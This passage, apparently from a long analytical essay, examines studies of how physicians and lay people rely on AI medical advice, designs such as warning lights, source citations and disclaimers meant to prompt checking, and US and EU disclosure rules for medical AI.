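The physicians' task was much harder. They looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed their three most likely diagnoses. Autocomplete drew on a list of 445 diseases, but they had no short list to choose from. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, pityriasis rosea (a rash) or a rare lymphoma of the skin. The tool was right in about 79% of cases.

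Without help, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in 16.1%. The tool raised the first figure by 21.5 percentage points and the second by 43.5. First-choice accuracy rose most with the prediction alone, by 25.8 points, and least with the written explanation, by 17.7. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but the 8.1-point difference between these two gains was not statistically significant.

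Wrong predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by about 2 percentage points or less in every format. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors. This is hard to establish because the physicians started with only 11.5% accuracy, so they couldn't lose more than 11.5 points. If wrong predictions had reduced their correct answers by the same share as for lay people with written explanations (30%), their accuracy would have fallen by only about 3.5 points. With about 38 physicians per format, each seeing two or three wrong predictions, the study had too little data to detect a fall of that size reliably.

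The score also misses one way physicians could have followed bad advice. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the tool's wrong diagnosis would have deferred to it completely, but her score would have stayed at zero.

Orson Xu, the lead researcher, told MIT News that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. In this task, their own diagnosis was usually wrong. Physicians who used the tool put the right disease first in about 33% of cases, but would have done so in about 79% if they had copied its answers. They may have been resisting the tool's errors, but they also passed over a lot of correct advice, as the Kenyan clinicians did.

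Written explanations may still have helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between a physician's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with them and 0.08 without the tool. This could be useful even if the explanations add little to accuracy, because a doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are less reliable can refer those patients to a dermatologist.

The difference between lay people and physicians can't be attributed to expertise alone, because the two groups had different tasks. Lay people chose between two answers, which makes it easy to be right by chance and easy for bad advice to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Physicians had hundreds of possible answers. The groups also used different classifiers, and GPT-4V wrote for lay readers in one task and doctors in the other.

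The medical students provide a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they got some cases right when the tool was right but none when it was wrong. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. It was also 7.3 points higher among those who knew less about skin disease. Participants who did better on three trick arithmetic puzzles, which test whether people check an obvious answer, were less often deferential.

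This definition can label people deferential when they are only inaccurate. Suppose a lay participant ignores the tool completely and is right 60% of the time. She has a 16% chance (0.4²) of missing both of the cases that the tool gets wrong, and so of being labelled deferential. If she were right 80% of the time, the chance would be only 4%. The researchers found that deferential lay people had been less accurate without the tool (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others), and they concluded that those who most need help are the most easily misled. That may be true, but the definition would produce some of this difference even if nobody deferred.

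### Seeing the tool's answer first

Participants saw the tool's prediction at the start in half the conditions and gave their own diagnosis first in the others. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy, which differed by half a point for lay people and 2 points for physicians.

When the prediction came first, the share of deferential participants was higher by an average of 8.4 points among lay people and by 19 points among physicians who saw written explanations. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that these explanations "produced particularly strong deference" in physicians when they came first.

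The preprint's statistics don't support a claim that strong. Adjusting for age, experience and other factors reduced the 19-point difference to 12, and neither this difference nor those among lay people were statistically significant. The 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four physicians. The preprint's abstract contains an even stronger claim, that seeing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. An effect of order is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

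### Whether lay people can tell good answers from bad

The dermatology participants knew that the tool could be wrong and had a photograph to check it against, but someone who reads an answer to a general medical question often has only the text. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how 300 lay people judged such answers. *NEJM AI* later published it as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025).

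The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where people ask physicians questions, and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians rated whether each of the model's answers was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Based on these ratings, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low. The researchers then selected 30 doctors' replies, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones, and showed each participant ten of the 90.

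In the first experiment, 98 participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each reply. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' replies, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, which is close to chance. Yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5, whether their guess was right or wrong.

Failing to recognise an AI's writing does a patient no harm if the advice is good, so the second experiment matters more. In it, 96 participants rated the replies without being told who had written them. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' replies. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' replies and said they were just as likely to follow them, including advice that could have harmed them or sent them to a doctor unnecessarily.

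One published example shows how hard the task is. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said it would not, because the trapped air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The model's answer was that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". A lay reader could mistake this for a careful answer because it expresses uncertainty. Only someone who knows where the air usually comes from would see that the answer overlooks the cause.

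However, the "low accuracy" group included doubtful answers as well as wrong ones, because an answer that one physician called accurate and three rated "maybe" went into it. The doctors' replies were also short posts on a website, some of them hard to follow, so matching them is a lower standard than matching what a doctor would say in a consultation. Participants found the AI answers easier to understand, with average ratings above 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the doctors' replies.

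The answers are also old and short, averaging 40 to 44 words, while current chatbots write much longer ones and make fewer medical errors. But the remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to spot. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, which used GPT-5, lay people's trust in the model's replies was almost unrelated to how accurate physicians rated those replies.

### What a label changes

Telling patients that AI wrote the advice might make them more careful. In a further experiment by Shekar and colleagues, lay people trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they were told the answers came from a doctor. Medical experts also rated AI answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source.

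In both cases the label changed the rating of text that was equally accurate with or without it. Some scepticism about a source is reasonable when readers can't check the content, but the reported effect on lay people concerned the accurate answers, where extra caution helps least. An honest AI label could therefore make patients trust good advice less without helping them identify bad advice.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong, and patients follow 80% of each kind, or 64 right and 16 wrong. A label then makes them warier of all the advice, so they follow 70% of each kind, or 56 right and 14 wrong. Because of the label, they avoid two pieces of wrong advice but also ignore eight more pieces of right advice. When wariness reduces the use of all advice equally, this ratio always matches the ratio of right to wrong advice the chatbot gives, here four to one.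 The label is therefore worthwhile only if following wrong advice is more than four times as harmful as ignoring right advice. That threshold rises as the chatbot becomes more accurate, because more of the advice patients ignore is right.

Wrong predictions with written explanations lowered the dermatology participants' accuracy by 21 points, even though their instructions had told them that the predictions came from an AI. The study had no group that was unaware of the AI, so it can't show whether knowing about it made this drop smaller.

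Shekar and colleagues also found that lay people and experts valued a doctor's involvement in delivering the advice, even though they judged the AI answers more thorough and accurate. A note that a doctor has reviewed an AI draft may therefore reassure patients more than the draft alone. Whether that reassurance is justified depends on how carefully the doctor read the draft. Even trained physicians did much worse with flawed advice in the trial with planted errors.

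## Ways of presenting advice so that readers check it

A label that makes readers warier of all AI advice leads them to reject good advice along with bad. A better design would direct their attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. Researchers have tried several designs on physicians but very few on patients.

| What the reader sees | Mistake it should prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A rating and coloured light beside the advice | Accepting wrong advice | Randomized trial with 72 physicians |
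| A comparison of the reader's opinion with the model's | Overlooking a diagnosis | Randomized trial with 70 physicians |
| The model's answer only after the reader has decided | Adopting the model's view without thinking | Comparisons of the two orders |
| Passages from the sources behind the answer | Believing unsupported claims | Study of 46 physicians, all of whom saw sources |
| How often repeated runs disagree | Treating an unstable answer as settled | Proposal only |
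| Questions about missing symptoms | Acting on advice based on half the story | Simulated patients |
| A disclaimer | Mistaking the answer for a doctor's advice | Experiments on how people perceive a text |

### A traffic light beside the advice

In the flawed-advice trial in Pakistan, 20 hours of training did not stop planted errors from reducing physicians' accuracy. The same group then tested whether an on-screen warning would help, in the June preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

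The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw a behavioural nudge, a prompt that influences people without restricting their choices. It had two parts: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating of the particular recommendation with a coloured light. The trial's registration, reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, explains how the light worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each gave their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

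- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%
- green if it was 100%

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the three models give confidence scores of 95%, 90% and 70%. The average is 85%, so the light is red. The light is green only if all three scores are 100%.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The final diagnosis counts for most of this score. Another copy of the registration, from Syfrah (2026), gives 18 points for the most accurate final diagnosis and no more than one point for any other item. If a case is worth 30 points, as the scheme seems to imply, the improvement is equivalent to about one more correct diagnosis in eight cases.

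The 7.6 points are an average over right and wrong advice, and very different effects could produce it:

| Change with sound advice | Change with flawed advice | Average |
|---|---|---|
| +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 points |
| None | +15.2 points | +7.6 points |
| −5 points | +20.2 points | +7.6 points |

In the last row, the nudge protects physicians from errors but also makes them reject advice they should have followed. The registered outcomes are the overall score and the accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis, so they don't measure these wrong rejections or the extra time physicians spent. The interval is also wide, ranging from a gain of 1.4 points, which would hardly matter, to 13.9 points, which would match the whole loss from flawed advice in the group's earlier trial.

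The light may work less well on mistakes that a model makes naturally. GPT-5.1 was one of the three models that rated the advice, and it may have detected the planted errors easily because they were not its own. It could rate its own mistakes highly, and the other two models might share those mistakes.

Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which also makes a warning more useful than it would be with an accurate model. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones:

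| Out of 100 recommendations | 50 are wrong | 10 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red light on wrong advice | 40 | 8 |
| Red light on right advice | 10 | 18 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 80% | 31% |

With the more accurate model, most red lights are false alarms. Physicians who follow them will reject a lot of sound advice, and those who check each one may eventually stop checking.

The trial also can't show that physicians checked the advice more carefully. A physician who sees a red light can discard the recommendation without reading it. The nudge also gave physicians the combined opinion of three models, and that information alone could have improved their scores.

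### Comparing two opinions

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its opinion with the physician's. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked on up to six vignettes in an hour. In one group, 43 physicians wrote their own assessment using ordinary resources, then pasted it into the system along with the case. In the other, 27 physicians read the model's assessment before writing their own.

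The system could then display both opinions in a table listing each possible diagnosis, who suggested it, and the evidence for and against it. This should help a physician notice a diagnosis she has overlooked or a weak argument for one she favours. She could also question the model before giving her final answer.

| | Average score | Gain over ordinary resources (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% | – |
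| Physician's opinion first | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Model's opinion first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15.0) |
| Model alone | 87% | – |

The abstract gives 90% for the model alone, which seems to be its median score of 89.5%. With either figure, the physicians and the model together did no better than the model alone, as *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, also points out.

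Everett and colleagues credit the design for the improvement, because an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues used the same vignettes and found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. But the two trials enrolled different physicians, and 32% of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one. Only a trial that randomly assigned physicians to the ordinary chatbot or the special version could show whether the design caused the improvement. The 75% baseline also comes from the first answers of the group that decided first, so some of that group's gain may come from reconsidering the case.

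After the comparison, physicians who had decided first improved their score on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but lowered it in 12 (about 8% of all cases). The researchers did not plant errors, so these figures can't show how often physicians would give in to a wrong opinion.

The two opinions were often not independent. In the 29 cases examined from each group, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician's assessment was already in the chat, compared with 3% when the model went first. The physician's answer sometimes influenced the model even though it had been instructed to disregard that answer. A physician who then reads that the model agrees may just be seeing her own answer repeated. Software could prevent this by getting the model's opinion before sending it the physician's. The system also left out the comparison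 in 10% of the cases where physicians went first.

### Asking the reader to decide first

Readers who commit to an answer before seeing the model's have something to compare it with. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, physicians who decided first scored significantly lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points, than those who saw the model's answer first. Their overall score was 3 points lower, but that difference was not significant. In the dermatology experiment, the order did not significantly affect final accuracy.

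Neither result shows that deciding first is useless. The model in Everett's trial was much better than the physicians, so any design that made them follow it more closely would tend to raise their average. Deciding first is meant to help when the model is wrong, and a trial in which the model is mostly right gives little chance to see this benefit.

Physicians took about a minute longer per case when they decided first (an average of 688 seconds) than when the model's advice came first (631 seconds). This difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure. An extra minute may be acceptable for a difficult diagnosis, but it would be about a tenth of the median consultation in the Kenyan clinics.

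Patients who decide first run a different risk, because they may type their guess into the chat and bias the model's answer. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports that biased statements from simulated patients substantially lowered the diagnostic accuracy of six models. Changing the prompt offered limited protection. A system that combined a conversational model with a reasoning model recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the researchers did not test it on real patients. The woman with chest tightness could safely form her own opinion first if she left "so it's probably that" out of her message.

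### Linking claims to sources

A link lets the reader check whether a source supports a claim. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines how physicians use the chance to check. The study's system answers questions by searching dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and it shows the passages it used.

Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. They then saw the system's answer and the passages that came with it, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

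Physicians judged that only 60.6% of the source passages supported the answer, and they found no supporting passage for about a fifth of the questions. The system was right on 92.9% of questions with a supporting passage and 65.8% of those without one, so the physicians' judgements were a useful sign of whether an answer was correct.

The trouble appears in the cases where either the physician or the system was wrong at first, but not both:

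| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| System right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| System wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians usually gave up their own correct one, a far larger change than the apparent support justified. Physicians saw support in 71% of the cases where the system was right (121 of 171) and 48% of those where it was wrong (23 of 48). That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, enough to raise an even chance that the system was right to only about 60%.

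A cited passage can be genuine and relevant without establishing the claim. Suppose a chatbot recommends the antibiotic doxycycline to a pregnant woman with rosacea, a skin condition, and links to a guideline that recommends the drug for rosacea. The link works and the guideline covers the right disease, but doctors generally avoid doxycycline in pregnancy. A reader has to notice that the passage doesn't cover pregnant patients.

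These results can't prove that the passages caused the physicians to change their minds. Physicians saw the system's answer before they judged its sources, so someone already persuaded by the answer may have read the passages generously. No group saw answers without sources, and the figures for wrong advice are based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues call for an experiment that separately varies the accuracy of the answer and the quality of its sources.

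Chanda and colleagues also propose that systems warn readers when a search found little, show whether a passage proves the answer or only matches its subject, and require a check before the reader changes an answer. The required check may not be enough, because the physicians in their study already had to judge every passage before revising. Judging the passages took effort even with the relevant sentences highlighted, and someone using a chatbot at home can leave the links unopened. In an earlier experiment that Chanda and colleagues cite, people trusted an answer more when it had citations, even if researchers had chosen those citations at random.

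### Showing uncertainty or disagreement

A percentage beside an answer is the simplest way to show uncertainty, but ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. A developer could instead run the same question several times and show how much the answers vary. Such variation occurred in Everett's trial, where the system sometimes gave different physicians different assessments of the same vignette, but each physician saw only one of them.

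For the chest-pain message, a chatbot might report that it recommended seeing a doctor this week in seven of ten runs and calling an ambulance in the other three. The woman would then know that a calm reply could easily have been an urgent one. But repeated runs can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, and ten matching wrong answers might reassure her more than one would. Running the model ten times also costs more, and she would still need advice on what to do about a split result.

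Orson Xu, who led the dermatology study, proposes a plainer warning. He told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes tell people, "You should not rely heavily on this answer." The warning would help only if developers could identify which answers need it. His team has not reported testing such a message.

Open disagreement can have other drawbacks. MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania State University study in which participants had more confidence in a doctor's recommendation when an AI chatbot agreed with it. When the chatbot disagreed, they saw the medical question as less certain and the doctor as lazier. These effects occurred only when participants perceived the doctor as more human-like. Lower confidence is better if the doctor is wrong, but it could lead a patient to refuse treatment she needs.

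### Asking for missing symptoms

Warnings and sources do little good if the user never gives the model the decisive fact, as often happened in the Oxford trial. Having the model ask questions before it answers is meant to prevent this. Asking "What were you doing when the tightness started?" would probably have led the woman to mention the stairs.

The evidence for this remedy comes mainly from tests without real patients, such as the *MeDxAgent* benchmark. Simulated patients did much better than real ones in the Oxford study, so the benchmark's gains may not carry over to real patients. OpenAI claims that its newer models ask more follow-up questions, but this does not show that they ask the right ones or that people make better decisions afterwards.

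Answering questions takes time, and a patient may give up before the end. In an emergency the delay could be dangerous, so a reply to someone with chest tightness would have to start with advice on when to call an ambulance. Patients can also answer inaccurately, or steer the conversation towards the disease they already suspect.

### Disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models add a disclaimer. They asked each model 500 health questions, based on common internet searches, three times each. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the one model from 2022 to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

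For medical images, the paper reports that the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is inconsistent with the paper's results for the four individual models from that year, which average about 10%, mostly because Gemini 2.0 Flash still added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its replies about chest X-rays.

Sharma and colleagues counted a reply only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. Advice to see a doctor did not qualify. They also accessed the models through the developer interface, so their count leaves out any permanent notice that an app displays around the chat.

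*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) uses a broader definition and reports almost the opposite result. It analysed 908 replies that four models generated in July 2025 to real patients' questions. In 97% of them, the model advised consulting a medical professional, at least if symptoms persisted or worsened. This advice was stronger for more urgent cases. GPT-4o rated the replies, and its agreement with two doctors who rated a sample was moderate to substantial.

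Advice to see a doctor can be too common to be informative. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an explicit or urgent referral in 89% of its replies, but only 66% of the questions were of intermediate or high urgency. Even if all of those questions received a referral, at least two-thirds of the low-urgency questions must have received one too. A patient who gets the same advice for a mild rash and a worrying lump may stop taking it seriously.

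There is little evidence that disclaimers make people check AI advice. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on AI-generated scientific information, in which the type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived the text and only minor effects on how they perceived the author. Those experiments measured opinions, not health decisions. The health workers in the Nigerian clinics, who were making real decisions, chose poorly among the model's recommendations despite a warning that some might be wrong.

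### What a clinician can check and a patient can't

Most of these designs assume that a suspicious reader can find out whether the advice is right. A clinician often can, by examining the patient, ordering a test, or consulting the full record. In Everett's trial, one physician noticed that the model had described a patient as having a fever when the vignette gave a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The physician pointed this out, and the model corrected the error.

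A clinician also knows what a good answer should contain. If a chatbot attributes chest tightness to reflux, she can ask why it has not ruled out a heart problem, and she can use an electrocardiogram and blood tests to check the diagnosis independently of the model. A patient may read the same explanation just as carefully and find nothing wrong. Xu told Columbia DBMI that people with less experience may treat the explanation as further proof that the diagnosis is right.

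A patient who opens a source still has to judge whether a guideline applies to someone of her age with her other illnesses, which even the dermatology physicians often got wrong. Asking a second chatbot gives her another opinion but no new observation of her body. A red light could warn her, but she would usually need a clinician to find out whether the warning was justified.

A patient knows what happened to her, even if she can't tell why it matters. For example, she can recognise that her chest tightness began on the stairs. A chatbot could use this knowledge by listing the facts behind its advice and asking her to correct them: "I have assumed that the tightness did not start with exertion. Is that right?" This would catch invented or missing details, but not a wrong conclusion drawn from correct ones. The method is still a proposal, and a trial would need to measure whether patients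 correct the list and whether the advice they then follow is safer.

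## What the law requires to be disclosed

Existing laws may let patients know that AI was involved in their medical advice, while clinicians may also get the data, methods and test results behind it. Far fewer laws cover the reasoning shown beside a particular answer.

### Notices to patients

California's *AB-3030 Health care services* (California Legislature, 2024), in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical matters. They must tell the patient that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. This notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and throughout an online chat.

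No notice is required if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Suppose a clinic's software tells the woman with chest tightness to take an antacid. The reply needs a notice if it goes out automatically, but not if a doctor reads the draft, misses the danger and sends it, although the words and the risk are the same. The exemption makes sense if review catches the errors, but physicians in the trial with planted errors often missed them, and the law sets no standard for how thorough the review must be.

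California's older ban on false medical titles explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025). The California Legislature's *AB 489 Health care professions*, approved in October 2025, extends the ban to companies that develop or deploy AI. Their products and advertising may not use terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply a healthcare licence.

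A chatbot would break this rule by introducing itself as a cardiologist, but not by giving the explanation that attributed the woman's symptoms to reflux, which included no claim to a licence. That explanation was convincing because it read like a doctor's reasoning, and AB 489 does not require such reasoning to be sound.

Medical boards can also act, as Pennsylvania's did over a chatbot in May 2026. Boards are mainly concerned with who may practise medicine, so a licensing case can end without settling whether the advice was good.

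Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design their systems so that people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The notice is most useful in cases such as a phone call to a clinic that is answered by a synthetic voice.

### The independent-review test

In American device law, disclosure can exempt software from regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, but in December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four criteria for this exemption. Software has to meet all of them:

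| Criterion | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Reads a doctor's written report on a heart tracing | Analyses the tracing itself |
| Works from medical information | Uses symptoms, laboratory results and clinical guidelines | Uses genetic data with no established relevance to the diagnosis |
| Gives recommendations to a healthcare professional | Shows a doctor a ranked list of diagnoses | Shows the list to a patient |
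| Enables the professional to review the basis independently | Identifies the guideline, the patient data used and any missing data | Raises an alarm for sepsis that needs an immediate response |

The last criterion is the independent-review test. The software must be intended to let a clinician examine the basis for its recommendations, so that she relies mainly on her own judgement. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

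- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is for
- the information it needs and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- relevant facts about the particular patient, including any missing or unexpected data

These are recommendations, and a developer may satisfy the statute in another way. Most concern disclosure of basis, but one of the FDA's examples comes closer to disclosure of reasoning. In it, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and clinicians know that the developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The software still fails the test because clinicians can't tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether the developer kept the training and validation cases separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

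Software for critical, urgent decisions also fails, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA cites automation bias, which it expects to increase when people have to act quickly.

### The January 2026 revision

Critics argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The agency replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version with a minor correction on January 29. It did not ask for public comment beforehand, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider unusual for changes of this size.

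Software that gives a single answer still fails the third criterion, because the FDA regards a specific diagnosis as a directive and not a recommendation. But the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one FDA example, a tool that gives doctors differential diagnoses may show just one condition when the alternatives are highly improbable.

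But a doctor may be using the tool to find out whether the alternatives are improbable. If it wrongly dismisses angina, it will show only reflux, and she will not see the diagnosis that might have made her doubt the answer. The FDA expects her to review and finalise the output, so the leniency is safest for a doctor who would have thought of angina anyway.

The FDA also stopped counting urgency against software under the third criterion, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). Urgency still counts against software under the independent-review test, so software for emergencies gains little from the change.

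### Applying the test to a language model

The guidance mentions AI only once, in a list of possible methods, so developers have to work out how the test applies to a language model. Suppose the woman's family doctor types her symptoms into a chatbot built for clinicians. It replies with a ranked list of possible diagnoses, the guideline it used, a note of what information is missing and its results on similar patients. This product could plausibly pass the test.

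The description of the data may be the hardest part. It should let a clinician judge whether the data represent her own patients. A company that builds its product on another developer's general-purpose model may not know enough about the training data to write one. The company could still test the finished product on a well-described group of patients and publish the results.

Urgency can also keep software from qualifying for the FDA's new leniency. In the agency's examples, software that predicts future heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can qualify, but the same software remains a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that uses reports of heart tracings and enzyme results to identify a possible heart attack also remains a device.

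People may use the same text box to ask a language model about a mild rash or about chest tightness. The developer can state that the product is not for emergencies, but even a doctor may not know that a case is an emergency until she has worked through it. The statement could help the developer legally, but it would not prevent anyone from using the product for chest pain.

The statutory test also depends on what the software is intended to enable, which is different from what clinicians do with it. In the study of dermatology guidelines, physicians could see the source passages but usually abandoned a correct answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing. A demanding test would include wrong recommendations and count how many the clinicians rejected, but the guidance does not specify this.

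### Software for patients

The exemption covers only software for healthcare professionals. The FDA considers software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers to meet the definition of a device. This fits the logic of the independent-review test because, as National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out, a patient may rely on an answer more heavily than a professional would.

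None of the chatbots people consult about their symptoms has FDA authorisation, so a patient can receive a diagnosis from a product the agency has never assessed. MedTech Dive reports that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none with generative AI. This is partly because device status depends on a product's intended use, and OpenAI's terms state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA also chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk software.

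In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. One question the FDA is considering is whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to patients any less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The woman's chatbot mentioned a doctor, but its advice was still unsafe because it also told her she could wait.

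Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that the agency is also considering testing the competence of these products, somewhat as medicine tests doctors. Tests might examine whether a product recognises urgent situations and explains its uncertainty. That would protect patients more than a disclaimer, because somebody would have checked the advice before patients relied on it.

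The paper creates no requirements, however. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it isn't even draft guidance. Comments closed on October 19, and the FDA received hundreds of them, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### Rules for health records and hospitals

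A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers developers of certified electronic health records. If they supply a predictive tool, they must let its users see 31 items of information about it, including its intended use, training data, test performance, and uses to avoid. This detailed disclosure of the tool's basis goes to hospitals and clinicians, not to patients.

In December 2025, as part of a programme of deregulation, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove the requirement to disclose these items. The proposal has no effect until the department makes it final, so a hospital that relies on this information should check the current rule before it buys a tool.

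The European Union's AI Act sets broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must tell the organisations using these systems what the systems are for, how accurate they are and what their limitations are. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties until December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including emergency triage of patients, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, which include many medical devices.

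The AI Act also comes closer than most laws to giving people a right to know the reasoning behind a decision. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. A patient could use it if a hospital relied on a triage system to send her home, but the woman in the invented case could not, because she made the decision herself after reading the chatbot's advice.

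### California's protection of clinical judgement

California's AB 1979, signed on September 30, 2026 and effective January 1, 2027, restricts how AI is used in patient care but doesn't require any new disclosure. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider can still exercise independent judgement when an AI system informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to independently perform a clinical function that requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

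CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces successive summaries of the bill, which show that an earlier version would have prevented clinical decisions based solely on an AI system's output. The final law protects a clinician's ability to disagree with the system but does not require her to form her own opinion. A clinic that lets its doctors freely override AI diagnoses may meet this duty even if one of them accepts every diagnosis without reading the explanation.

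AB 1979 also applies California's medical privacy law to businesses that offer healthcare chatbots to consumers. A chatbot qualifies only if, among other conditions, the company markets it as supporting health services. The privacy law protects what people tell such a chatbot about their symptoms, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of the replies.

### What a reader would learn from full compliance

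| Rule | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What compliance provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 | Healthcare providers | Patients | Notice that AI wrote an unreviewed message |
| AB 489 | AI developers and deployers | The public | No false claim to a medical licence |
| EU notice duty | AI providers | People dealing with the system | Notice that it is AI |
| Independent-review test | Developers who want the exemption | Clinicians | Basis of the recommendation |
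| HTI-1 | Developers of certified records | Clinicians and hospitals | Basis of predictive tools |
| EU high-risk duties, once in force | AI providers | Organisations using the system | Purpose, accuracy and limitations |
| AB 1979 | Healthcare providers | Clinicians and their patients | Room for a clinician to disagree |

Complying with these rules would not show a reader whether a particular diagnosis is right. Accuracy figures come closest, but they don't identify which answers are wrong.

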